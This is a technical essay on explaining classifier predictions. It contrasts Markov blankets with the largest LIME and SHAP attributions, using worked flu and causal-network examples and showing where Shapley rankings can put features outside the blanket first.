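# Explaining classifier predictions by Markov blankets or by the largest feature attributions

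## Two ways to explain a classifier's prediction

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. It learns from a table of past cases, in which each row is one case and each column, or feature, records one fact about it. Many classifiers combine features in ways that nobody can follow by reading the program, so researchers have built methods that explain a single prediction by naming the features that matter to it. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, score every feature, and their users pick out the features with the largest scores. The alternative is to name a Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant.

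*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, illustrates the method with a classifier that predicts a patient has flu. LIME's explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about the disease.

A slightly larger version of the example illustrates both kinds of explanation. Suppose a clinic records six features of each patient: contact with someone who has flu, a schoolchild at home, sneezing, headache, a painkiller taken that day, and hay fever. The outcome is whether the patient really has flu, and the output is what the classifier returns, say a probability of 0.47. The output can be wrong about the outcome, and the two can have different Markov blankets, so an author has to state which one is the target, the variable whose blanket they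 mean. In this example, the target is the outcome.

### Causes, effects and explaining away

Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given Z if the same holds for anyone who already knows Z. In symbols:

P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) · P(Y | Z), for every value of Z that can occur.

For example, taking a painkiller is evidence of flu, because flu causes headaches and people with headaches take painkillers. But once a doctor knows whether the patient has a headache, knowing that they took a painkiller provides no further evidence of flu.

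A causal graph represents such relations by arrows from causes to effects, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. In *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection*, Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2010) use a practical test for causation, in which A causes B if an experimenter sets A to randomly chosen values and the probabilities of B differ between those values. Setting a variable this way, rather than observing its value, is called an intervention. An arrow from A to B means that A is a direct cause of B, so that changing A can still change the probabilities of B when the experimenter holds all other variables in the graph fixed. The target's direct causes are its parents, its direct effects are its children, and the other direct causes of its children are its spouses.

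| Feature | Place in the causal graph | In the Markov blanket of flu? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a flu patient | parent of flu | yes |
| Sneezing | child of flu | yes |
| Headache | child of flu | yes |
| Hay fever | spouse of flu (it also causes sneezing) | yes |
| Schoolchild at home | cause of contact | no |
| Painkiller taken | effect of headache | no |

Hay fever is the surprising entry, since it neither causes flu nor results from it. To see why it belongs, suppose, ignoring the other features, that 10% of patients have flu and 20% have hay fever, independently of each other. Patients sneeze with probability 0.9 if they have both conditions, 0.8 if they have exactly one, and 0.1 if they have neither. Multiplying these probabilities gives the figures for the four kinds of patient.

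| Sneezing | Hay fever | Share of all patients | Probability of flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 16.2% | 0.111 |
| yes | no | 13.6% | 0.471 |
| no | yes | 3.8% | 0.053 |
| no | no | 66.4% | 0.024 |

A doctor who knows only that a patient has hay fever should leave the probability of flu at 10%. If she knows only that the patient sneezes, the probability is 27.5%. If she then learns that the patient has hay fever, it falls to 11.1%, because hay fever already accounts for the sneezing, and if she learns that the patient does not, it rises to 47.1%. Judea Pearl (1988), in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, discusses this pattern as "explaining away". In general, two independent causes become dependent once someone learns of their shared effect, or of anything that effect causes, directly or indirectly.

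### The Markov blanket

A sufficient set is any set of features that contains all the table's information about the target. All six of the clinic's features together form one, trivially. The Markov blanket is the smallest sufficient set. (Usage varies. Pearl's name for the smallest set is "Markov boundary", and some authors call any sufficient set a blanket.) For a target Y and a full set of features X, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, write the defining property as

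P(Y | X) = P(Y | X_MB),

where X_MB stands for the features in the blanket. Whoever knows the blanket gains nothing about Y from the rest of the table.

*Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) states that parents, children and spouses form a sufficient set in any network of this kind. This is because of how the routes along which one variable carries information about another open and close. The route from schoolchild to contact to flu closes for someone who knows about the contact, and the route from flu to headache to painkiller closes for someone who knows about the headache. A route on which two arrows meet head to head works the opposite way. Flu and hay fever both point at sneezing, and the route between them stays closed until someone learns about the sneezing.

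Suppose the doctor knows all parents and children of flu. This closes every route that leaves flu through a parent and every route that runs through a child to the child's own effects. But knowing the children also opens the routes that run through them to their other causes. If the clinic also recorded the pollen count, which causes hay fever, the count would affect the diagnosis of a sneezing patient. Knowing the spouse, in this case hay fever, closes this kind of route.

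The theorem guarantees that this sufficient set is also the smallest only under faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the causal graph. Faithfulness would fail if, for example, old age made people more vulnerable to flu but also more likely to get vaccinated, and the two influences happened to cancel exactly. Age and flu would then be independent in the data although arrows connect them in the graph. Aliferis and colleagues explain that, under faithfulness, the Markov blanket of a variable is unique and consists of exactly its parents, children and spouses.

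The theorem makes it possible to find the blanket without knowing the whole graph, and several algorithms rely on this. But the blanket doesn't necessarily show which of its members are causes. A graph with an arrow from X to Y and a graph with the arrow reversed can fit the same observations equally well. Both put X in the blanket of Y, so an analyst can find the right set without knowing that headaches are an effect of flu. Aliferis and colleagues also require the table to include every common cause of any two of its variables before the members can be read as direct causes, direct effects and spouses. Few medical tables can be guaranteed to meet this requirement.

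The Markov blanket was first used in machine learning for feature selection, which means deciding which columns a classifier should use. In *Toward Optimal Feature Selection*, Koller and Sahami (1996) argued that a feature should be dropped if it adds little or no information to the remaining features. Their criterion removes both irrelevant and redundant features, and they gave an efficient algorithm that approximates it. The usual practice was, and often still is, to score every feature separately and keep the top k. The choice between selecting a set and cutting off a ranking is therefore older than LIME and SHAP.

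The Markov blanket is the best possible selection of features only if the learning method can represent the target's probabilities given the blanket, and the measure of success requires exact probabilities from as few features as possible. A clinic that only wants a correct yes or no may need fewer features than the blanket contains.

### How LIME computes its scores

An attribution is a number that measures how much a feature contributed to an output. LIME gets its attributions by replacing the classifier near one case with a linear formula simple enough to read. It needs no access to the classifier's inner workings.

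It begins by generating a perturbed sample: artificial inputs that vary the case at hand, each with the label that the classifier returns for it. For tables, the LIME package generates 5,000 such inputs by default. Each one gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original case, π = exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. LIME then looks for the linear formula g that comes closest to the classifier f on the weighted sample, which means minimising

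Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

over all artificial inputs z, while using no more than a fixed number of features. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

The flu numbers are small enough to do this by hand. Take the patient who sneezes and has no hay fever, and suppose the classifier returns exactly the probabilities in the table, so that its output for her is 0.471. Let the perturbed sample contain the four kinds of patient equally often, and choose σ so that the weight halves with every feature on which an artificial patient differs from her. The coefficient for sneezing is then a weighted average of the difference that sneezing makes without hay fever and with it:

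⅔ · (0.471 − 0.024) + ⅓ · (0.111 − 0.053) = 0.317.

The same calculation gives the absence of hay fever a coefficient of 0.230. Sneezing comes first, and both features count in favour of flu.

These values depend on σ, which sets the width of the neighbourhood. The fitted formula is also inexact, returning 0.427 for this patient when the classifier's output is 0.471. A linear formula cannot reproduce an interaction like explaining away. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that a strongly non-linear classifier may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the case, and suggest showing the user an estimate of how well the formula fits.

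### How SHAP computes its scores

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) designed SHAP so that the features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the base value, which is the average output over all cases. In the flu example, the output is 0.471 and the base value is 0.100, so the scores add up to 0.371.

The division follows a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game. Let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in a set S are known. Reveal the features one at a time, and credit each with the change in expected output at the moment it arrives. Since the credit depends on the order of arrival, the rule averages over all orders. For feature i among n features, the Shapley value is

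φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction looks forbidding, but it is only the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i, as Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain.

With two features there are two orders, and the formula shrinks to half of what a feature contributes alone plus half of what it contributes after the other one. For the patient who sneezes and has no hay fever, four expected outputs are enough:

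- with nothing known, 0.100
- with only the sneezing known, 0.275
- with only the absence of hay fever known, 0.100
- with both known, 0.471

Sneezing therefore receives ½ · (0.275 − 0.100) + ½ · (0.471 − 0.100) = 0.273. The absence of hay fever receives ½ · (0.100 − 0.100) + ½ · (0.471 − 0.275) = 0.098. The two scores add up to 0.371, which is the total increase from 0.100 to 0.471. The absence of hay fever gets its whole score from the order in which sneezing is added first, so its score measures the effect of explaining away.

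To find the expected output with only the sneezing known, the calculation averaged over patients who sneeze, more than half of whom have hay fever. Filling in missing features in line with the known ones in this way gives conditional Shapley values. One can also fill them in from all patients, only 20% of whom have hay fever. This gives marginal Shapley values, which here are 0.306 for sneezing and 0.065 for the absence of hay fever. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional version, but their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, estimates it by treating the features as independent. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that this computes something close to the marginal version. The two versions are sure to agree only when the features are independent, which hay fever and sneezing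 are not.

The main argument for SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee require that the scores add up to the output (local accuracy), that a missing feature scores zero, and that a feature's score never falls when the classifier changes but relies on that feature at least as much as before. Only Shapley values meet all three requirements. But the theorem takes the method of filling in missing features as given, so it gives no reason to prefer the conditional or the marginal version.

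The theorem also shows how close LIME and SHAP are. Kernel SHAP is a weighted linear fit to artificial inputs, just like LIME, with different weights. An input that keeps k of the n features of the original case gets the weight

(n − 1) / ( C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight becomes infinite when k is 0 or n, which forces the formula to match the base value and the output exactly. LIME gave the patient herself a weight of only 1, and its formula missed her output by 0.043.

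### Where the list stops

LIME and both versions of SHAP give sneezing a larger attribution than hay fever, but the ratio ranges from less than 1.5 to nearly 5. With more features, the methods often rank them in different orders. Krishna and colleagues, whose study Sarpong and Commey cite, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

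A top-N explanation consists of the N features with the largest absolute attributions, so even a user who trusts one ranking has to choose N. LIME takes N as an input to its fit. Ribeiro and colleagues use a constant N and leave other values to future work, while the LIME package sets N to 10 by default for tabular data. The package adds features one by one when N is 6 or less. When N is 7 or more, it fits all the features at once and keeps the N with the largest weights, so the list for N = 7 may omit features that appear in the list for N = 6.

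In SHAP, N only sets how many scores the plot shows. The SHAP package computes all the scores, sorts them by size, and draws at most ten rows unless the user asks for more. In the example for its *waterfall plot*, a classifier predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The plot merges the three smallest scores into one row to stay within the limit, so being merged doesn't mean a feature is unimportant.

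Scores of zero may be too rare to mark where the list of features should stop. A feature that the classifier does not use gets a marginal Shapley value of exactly zero, but a trained classifier may make slight use of nearly every column. Conditional values are usually not zero even for redundant features. The painkiller, for example, is outside the blanket of flu, but it gets credit in every order in which it is added before the headache, because it then provides some information about flu. Any other stopping rule, such as covering 90% of the total, requires a threshold that the scores do not supply. Sarpong and Commey also cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that Shapley's axioms do not by themselves make the scores suitable for selecting a subset of features.

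Redundancy can also change which features rank highest. Kumar and colleagues derive formulas for how duplicating a feature changes conditional Shapley values. Suppose a nurse and a doctor each record whether the patient sneezes, and always agree. The formulas give each sneezing column a score of 0.120 and the absence of hay fever 0.130. With N = 1, the explanation switches from sneezing to the absence of hay fever, although the second sneezing column adds no information.

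A perfect copy also causes a problem for the Markov blanket. It violates faithfulness, and the target now has two smallest sufficient sets: hay fever with the nurse's column, and hay fever with the doctor's. But each set still has two members, and no user had to choose that number.

The Markov blanket does not show how much each feature matters. Of the clinic's six features, it contains contact, sneezing, headache and hay fever, in no order, so a doctor cannot tell from it whether contact counts for more than headache. It is also the same for every patient, because it is a property of the table. Attributions give each feature a magnitude for a particular patient and output. These magnitudes rank the features, but the ranking has no natural cutoff.

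## A feature outside the Markov blanket can get the largest Shapley value

*Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) gives one small network in which a feature outside the Markov blanket has a larger Shapley value than any feature inside it, and another in which the outside feature's value is larger than those of all the blanket's members combined. These examples matter to a user who keeps the N features with the largest attributions, because that user probably expects the blanket's members to come first.

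In both examples, Ma and Tourani use the Shapley formula to divide predictive performance over all cases, whereas the scores in the flu example divided the output for one patient. Here v(Z) measures how much better the best possible model predicts the target from a set of features Z than from no features. (Statisticians have divided the fit of linear regressions in this way since the 1980s, as Kumar and colleagues note.) Because the target is the outcome itself and each set of features gets its own ideally fitted model, the results describe how the features relate to the outcome, not how a particular trained classifier behaves.

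### Three causes and a bystander

Suppose A, B and C are three independent risk factors for two diseases. T is the severity of the first disease, which is the target, and S is the severity of the second:

T = A + B + C + noise
S = A + B + C + other noise

A, B, C and the two noise terms each have a variance of 4. No arrow connects T and S, and T doesn't cause any other variable in the table, so the Markov blanket of T is A, B and C. Once these three risk factors are known, S adds no information about T.

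Performance is R², the share of T's variance that the best linear prediction explains. T has four independent sources of variation, each with variance 4, so its variance is 16. One cause explains 4/16 = 0.25 of it, two causes explain 0.5, and three explain 0.75. The remaining quarter is noise that no feature records. S and T have a covariance of 12 because they share causes, so S alone explains 12² / (16 · 16) = 0.5625. S is by far the best single feature because it carries information about all three causes.

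To calculate R² for S combined with known causes, we subtract those causes from both S and T. With A subtracted, the remainders each have variance 12, and their covariance is 8. S then explains 8²/12 = 5.33 of the remaining variance and A explains 4, so R² is 9.33/16 = 0.583. With A and B subtracted, the remainders each have variance 8, and their covariance is 4. S explains 4²/8 = 2 and the two causes explain 8, so R² is 10/16 = 0.625. Once all three causes are known, S adds nothing and R² stays at 0.75.

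A feature is equally likely to be added in each of the four positions, so its Shapley value is the average of its gains across those positions.

| Position in the order | Average gain from S | Average gain from A |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.563 | 0.250 |
| Second | 0.333 | 0.174 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.125 |
| Shapley value | 0.255 | 0.165 |

B and C get the same score as A. A user who sets N to 3 therefore gets S and two of the causes, with an R² of 0.625. The blanket, which also has three features, reaches an R² of 0.75. A top-N explanation contains the whole blanket only when N is 4, and it then includes every feature in the table.

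Some feature selection methods repeatedly drop the lowest-ranked feature and recompute the scores. That doesn't help here, because after one cause is dropped, S gets 0.340 and the two remaining causes get 0.142 each, so all the causes are dropped before S. A method that used only the fourth row of the table would drop S first and lose no information.

S is neither a cause nor an effect of T. A drug that reduced the second disease without changing the risk factors would not affect the first disease, even though S has the largest Shapley value. Ma and Tourani point out that predictive models are not guaranteed to reflect causal relations, so explanations of those models are not guaranteed to either.

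### A cause that outscores both of its effects

The second network has three features. C takes four values equally often, and each value corresponds to one combination of two yes-or-no features, A and B. A and B each take the value that goes with C 95% of the time. A and B cause T, which is 90% likely when they agree and 5% or 15% likely when they differ. The blanket of T is A and B, and C affects T only through them.

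Performance is now the accuracy of the best guess. Without any features it is 0.5. A alone raises it only to 0.525, since A doesn't show whether the two agree, and the same goes for B. Together they reach 0.9. C nearly determines both, so it reaches 0.8235 alone and 0.8597 alongside either A or B. Its gain is therefore 0.3235 if it arrives first, 0.3347 if it arrives second, and 0 if it arrives last. The average is 0.219, while A and B get 0.090 each. (Ma and Tourani print the accuracy of A alone as 0.0525. This must be a misplaced decimal point, because 0.0525 would give C a score of 0.377 instead of the 0.219 they report.)

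This network isn't quite faithful, although Ma and Tourani describe it that way. C causes both A and B, but with these probabilities A and B happen to be exactly independent. If one value of C is made slightly more common than the others, A and B become dependent and the scores barely change, so the example still works.

The choice of accuracy matters more. Accuracy doesn't reward exact probabilities, because a model that returns 0.8 where the truth is 0.9 makes the same guess. Dividing the explained share of T's variance instead gives C 0.315 and A and B 0.165 each. C's score is still nearly twice that of either, but it is now less than their sum. It exceeds the sum again if A and B differ from C in 4% of cases rather than 5%. A feature outside the Markov blanket can therefore score higher than the whole blanket under either measure, but the published numbers establish this only for accuracy.

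### What the average leaves out

Each term in the Shapley sum is the gain from adding a feature to one set of other features. If the performance measure reaches its maximum only for exact probabilities, this gain is zero when the feature is independent of the target given that set, and positive otherwise. Ma and Tourani's theorems, which assume faithfulness, connect which gains are zero and which are positive to the feature's place in the causal graph.

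| Place in the graph | Gains |
|---|---|
| Parent or child of the target | positive for every set |
| Spouse only | zero for some sets, but positive given all other features |
| Connected to the target, but outside the blanket | positive for some sets, but zero given all other features |
| Not connected to the target by any path | zero for every set |

A feature with even one zero is neither a direct cause nor a direct effect. Hay fever, the spouse in the flu example, has a zero when nothing else is known.

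Whether a feature belongs to the Markov blanket depends on only one term in its Shapley value, the gain when all other features are already known. In the first network, S has a positive gain for seven of the eight possible sets, but not for the set that contains A, B and C, which gives the deciding term. The formula gives that term a weight of one quarter. In a table with 20 features, a Shapley value averages 524,288 terms, and nobody can recover the deciding term, which has a weight of 1/20, from the average. A large score may therefore come from a feature that is indispensable or from one that would be useful only if better features were missing.

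A redundant feature can have a positive Shapley value even when the features in the Markov blanket rank highest. Zheng and Raskutti (2026) illustrate this in *MinShap* with a chain in which X₁ causes X₂, X₂ causes X₃, and X₃ causes the target. The target's Markov blanket is X₃ alone. X₃ gets the largest score, 11/6, but X₂ gets 5/6 and X₁ gets 2/6, so the two redundant features receive 39% of the total.

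The situation is no better for single predictions. In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) study classifiers with outputs between 0 and 1, and relate each term of the Shapley value to a statistical test of whether the feature changes the distribution of the output, given a particular set of other features. They also show that if a feature has a Shapley value φ, the expected p-value for the hypothesis that it makes no difference, whichever other features accompany it, is at most 2 · (1 − φ), given enough random samples. To guarantee an expected p-value of at most 5%, φ would have to be at least 0.975. The patient's sneezing scored 0.273, which gives a bound of 1.45. This bound is uninformative because no p-value exceeds 1. Even rejecting the hypothesis would show only that the feature matters alongside some set of other features, which is also true of S in the first network.

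Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object to the averaging itself. Shapley designed his axioms for players who share a payoff, and they see no clear reason why a feature's importance in a statistical model should depend on all the smaller models one could have fitted. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) concludes that nonzero scores for irrelevant features undermine the use of Shapley values in feature selection, and therefore in scientific discovery.

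In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) argue that giving a stand-in some shared credit "is not an error", because different measures of importance serve different decisions. The first network partly supports this. A clinic that can take only one measurement should choose S, which has an R² of 0.5625, and it couldn't learn this from a list of the blanket's members. But that clinic needs to know how well each feature performs alone, and a clinic deciding whether to add S to its existing measurements needs to know the gain over all the others, which is zero. The Shapley value of 0.255 measures neither. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend Shapley values for dividing credit among several correlated measurements that capture the same thing.

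### Does a feature that screens off another score higher?

Ma and Tourani also prove a result in favour of Shapley values. Suppose feature j screens off feature i, meaning that i is independent of the target given j, while j still carries information about the target given i. According to their Theorem 7, j then has the larger Shapley value. If this were true in general, users could at least trust how Shapley values rank two features when one makes the other redundant.

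The proof subtracts one Shapley value from the other. Most terms cancel, and what remains is a weighted sum over all sets Z of other features:

φⱼ − φᵢ = Σ (positive weight) · ( v(Z ∪ {j}) − v(Z ∪ {i}) ).

If i adds nothing once j and Z are known, then v(Z ∪ {j}) equals v(Z ∪ {i, j}), which can't be smaller than v(Z ∪ {i}). If this holds for every set Z, no term in the difference between their Shapley values is negative, so j's value is at least as large as i's. But the theorem assumes that j screens off i only when Z is empty. When other features are known, i can add information even given j, because of explaining away.

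For a counterexample, let T and V be independent with variance 1, let S be their sum plus negligible noise, and let W be a weak measurement of T with an R² of 0.1. For instance, T might be the severity of a patient's flu, V the severity of their hay fever, S how much they sneeze, and W the reading of a poor thermometer. V is independent of T, even given the thermometer reading, so W screens off V from T. W also carries information about T whether or not the doctor knows V. By Theorem 7, W should score higher than V.

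Adding V first, or second after W, doesn't change R². Adding it second after S raises R² from 0.5 to almost 1, because subtracting the hay fever from the sneezing leaves the flu. The average gain in second place is therefore 0.25. W amounts to T plus noise of variance 9, and S is T plus noise of variance 1. Together they leave 1 / (1 + 1/9 + 1) = 0.474 of the variance of T unexplained, and adding V last removes nearly all of it.

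- V gets (0 + 0.25 + 0.474) / 3 = 0.241.
- W gains 0.1 in first place, 0.063 on average in second place and almost nothing in last place, so it gets 0.054.

The screened-off feature scores more than four times as high as the feature that screens it off. W is a direct effect of T and has a positive gain for every set, while V is a spouse whose gain is zero for several sets. The order of the scores is therefore also misleading about which feature is directly connected to the target.

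Zheng and Raskutti state an assumption that would repair the proof. They call it null monotonicity, and it says that if a feature adds nothing to some set, it adds nothing to any set containing that one. They argue that this follows from faithfulness as long as the outcome causes none of the features. That condition would exclude the counterexample, where flu causes sneezing. But they overlook features that share an effect. Suppose the outcome T is the sum of a strong cause L, with variance 0.99, and a weak cause W, with variance 0.01. Another feature, K, is the sum of L and an unrelated feature V, also with variance 0.99, plus negligible noise. T causes none of these features. W again screens off V from T, since V is independent of both W and T, yet V gets a Shapley value of 0.083 and W gets 0.010. V gets its credit in the orders where it is added after K but before L, because it then reveals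 how much of K comes from L.

The theorem does hold when one member of the blanket makes the outsider redundant whatever else is known. In the flu example, the painkiller is connected to flu only through the headache, so no further information can make it useful to a doctor who knows about the headache. The headache is then certain to get the larger share of predictive performance. An outsider can therefore get a larger share than every member of the blanket only if no single member always makes it redundant. Both of Ma and Tourani's outsiders meet this condition, because S combines traces of three causes and C nearly determines two.

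### How often this happens

Ma and Tourani call their two theorems about features outside the Markov blanket "possibility results", and leave open how common such cases are in real data. One example is enough to refute the claim that the largest Shapley values always identify the blanket, but it doesn't show whether they do so in a given dataset.

The result depends heavily on how often A and B differ from C. In the second network, each differs from C in 5% of cases. With performance still measured by accuracy, C outranks A and B only if that rate is below about 18%, and it outranks the two combined only if the rate is below about 8%.

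In some networks, a feature outside the Markov blanket can never get the largest Shapley value. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen describe a target that is the product of two independent features plus noise, and a proxy that has correlation ρ with the first feature. The proxy's Shapley share of the explained variance is ρ²/6, and the first feature's is 1/2 − ρ²/3. The proxy always gets some credit, but even at a correlation of 0.9 its share is 0.135, compared with 0.230 for the first feature. The two shares are equal only when the proxy is a perfect copy of the first feature.

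*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) searches systematically for misleading rankings, but it considers a different kind of redundancy. The paper studies classifiers with binary features and outputs, and it explains one output at a time. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the output. In one example, the first feature works as a switch. The classifier returns the second feature if the switch is 1 and the third if it is 0. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and the first two values guarantee it. The third feature is irrelevant to this prediction, but its Shapley value is 0.125 if all inputs are equally likely.

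Huang and Marques-Silva computed exact Shapley values for classifiers of this kind and reported that the failures they looked for, including irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones, are "not at all uncommon". But this finding doesn't apply to Markov blankets of an outcome. The third feature in the switch example is irrelevant to one prediction, but it is in the output's Markov blanket because it determines the output whenever the switch is 0. The calculations also treat all inputs as equally likely, which makes the features independent of one another. In Ma and Tourani's networks, features outside the blanket get their scores because they depend on features inside it.

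## The outcome in the world and the output of the model have different blankets

In Ma and Tourani's networks, the target is the outcome, but someone who asks why a classifier made a particular prediction is asking about the output. The same feature can be a child of the outcome and a parent of the output. For example, flu causes a cough, and once a nurse has recorded the cough, the record causes the classifier to return a higher probability of flu.

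Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal order in the world. They distinguish a patient's true features from the values entered into the program. The true features may be causes of the outcome, effects of it, or neither, but the entered values always cause the output because the program computes it from them. If a nurse ticks the wrong box, the prediction can change while the patient's health stays the same.

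### The output has only parents

*Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (Chen and Bhatia, 2024) turns this idea into a "predictive graph". Features may be connected in any way, but an arrow between a feature and the output can only point towards the output. In the paper's example, a model predicts a patient's symptom from age, disease and prescription. In an ordinary causal graph of the patient, changing the prescription has no effect on the symptom, but in the predictive graph it can change the predicted symptom.

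Since the output has no children, it has no spouses either, and its Markov blanket contains only its parents, the inputs the model responds to. Chen and Bhatia prove that if every combination of feature values is possible, these are exactly the features that still carry information about the output when all the other features are known.

The two blankets can still have the same members. If a classifier returns the exact probability of flu and every combination of features occurs, its output depends on a feature only if that feature adds information about flu. In the two-feature version of the flu example, both blankets consist of sneezing and hay fever, although hay fever is a spouse of flu and a parent of the output.

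This agreement can disappear when the classifier turns its probability into a yes or no. The probabilities in the example were 0.471 for sneezing without hay fever, 0.111 for sneezing with it, 0.053 for hay fever alone, and 0.024 for neither.

| What the classifier returns | Markov blanket of the output |
|---|---|
| the probability itself | sneezing and hay fever |
| yes if the probability is above 0.1 | sneezing |
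| yes if it is above 0.3 | sneezing and hay fever |
| yes if it is above 0.5 | empty |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier returns "no" for everyone, so its output doesn't depend on any feature. The outcome's blanket is the same in all four rows.

### A model that relies on a proxy

The two blankets may have no features in common. In Ma and Tourani's first network, the blanket of the first disease's severity T consists of the risk factors A, B and C, and excludes the second disease's severity S. But if a hospital uses the best linear model for predicting T from S alone, the blanket of the model's output is S. This model predicts that T will differ from its average by 0.75 times as much as S differs from its own.

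If the hospital explained the model's predictions by listing A, B and C, it would correctly identify the features that carry the information about T, but the model ignores all three. The list would also hide that the model fails when a drug lowers S by 4 without affecting the risk factors, because the prediction falls by 3 while T stays the same. A doctor could foresee this failure from the output's blanket, but that blanket would be a poor guide to treating the first disease.

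Even with a more accurate model, we would still need to say which target an explanation is about. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model doesn't justify a claim about how the phenomenon works, because reliability depends only on whether predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness only on whether the explanation matches the model. For example, the flu classifier's probabilities are exact, and a faithful explanation correctly reports that sneezing raises the output, yet sneezing doesn't cause flu. Oh and Jin accept such explanations as a source of hypotheses, provided that other theory or experiments support them.

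*FADO* (2026) trains a neural network on simulated tables to predict, without using the classifier, how much an intervention on each feature would change the outcome. The resulting ranking is about the outcome in the world, so it would not explain why a bank's program rejected someone.

### Children and spouses in a perturbed sample

If an analyst varies every feature independently and lets the classifier label the results, the only arrows in the true graph run from the features that the classifier uses to its output. This matters for explainers such as LINDA-BN and LaPLACE, which look for a Markov blanket in inputs labelled by a classifier. If a search of independently varied inputs finds a child or a spouse of the output, the finding must come from sampling error, an imperfect search, or an arrow whose direction the data don't determine, rather than from an effect of the disease.

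Sampling error can make independent features look related. With twenty independent features, testing each of the 190 pairs once at the 5% level wrongly connects about ten pairs.

Chen and Bhatia's experiments give an idea of how often searches go wrong. They generated random causal models with 100 variables and drew 100,000 rows from each. The algorithms found the output's direct causes with an average accuracy of 93% to 97% when there were seven, and 85% to 90% when there were ten. If an algorithm returned too many features, Chen and Bhatia kept only as many as there were true causes, which helped the algorithm because no ordinary user would know that number. The features in these tests were causally connected to one another, so error rates could be different for features that vary independently.

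The direction of some arrows remains ambiguous however large the sample is. If the classifier responds to only one feature, for example, the arrow between that feature and the output could point either way. A second feature usually resolves the direction, because two independent features that become dependent once the output is known must both point towards it. One exception is a classifier that returns yes if exactly one of two features is present, when the analyst makes each feature present half the time. Any two of the three variables are then independent, and any two determine the third, so the data fit equally well with a graph in which the output and the first feature jointly cause the second. A search that settles on this graph reports the second feature as a child of the output and the first as a spouse, although both are parents.

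The analyst can rule out such graphs before the search begins. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) does this by forbidding arrows from the output to any feature. The paper applies the method to a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 239 images and seven findings from radiologists' reports. Across 100 resampled versions of the data, the findings that most consistently appeared as possible causes of the output were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration, and fluid around the lung. Pneumonia can cause fluid around a patient's lung, but in this graph the arrow runs from the fluid to the prediction. Some arrows still varied between indicating a definite cause and only a possible one. The network's inputs were pixels, so a finding could be associated with the output through something else in the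 image.

The features must vary independently. Suppose a classifier returns yes at random, with exactly the probabilities in the flu example. Among real patients, its answers are related to sneezing and hay fever just as flu is. It returns yes for 10% of patients with hay fever and 10% of those without, so a flawless search with unlimited data would label hay fever a spouse and sneezing a child. The search would find the correct members of the blanket but give them the wrong roles. If the analyst keeps both features as common as before but varies them independently, the classifier returns yes for 7.0% of artificial patients with hay fever and 15.7% of those without, and the search can identify both features as parents.

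### The copied feature

Janzing and colleagues use a very small example to show how marginal and conditional Shapley values differ. A model has two inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

For a case in which both inputs are 1, the expected outputs are as follows.

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
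| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. The conditional version uses the fact that x₁ is 1 whenever x₂ is 1. The marginal version sets x₂ to 1 but still draws x₁ from all cases. The conditional Shapley value of x₂ is therefore ½ · (1 − 0.5) + ½ · (1 − 1) = 0.25, the same as that of x₁. The marginal values are 0 for x₂ and 0.5 for x₁.

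As with the two identical sneezing columns, the copy gives the output two Markov blankets, {x₁} and {x₂}, even though the model never uses x₂. According to *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023), the blanket is unique if every combination of values has a positive probability. That condition fails here because the combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) never occur.

The problem can also arise without exact copies. *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) describes a target for which A can replace C, and the pair D and E can replace B. This gives four sets from which no feature can be dropped, two with three features and two with four. If an algorithm returns only one of these sets, the user will not know about the others.

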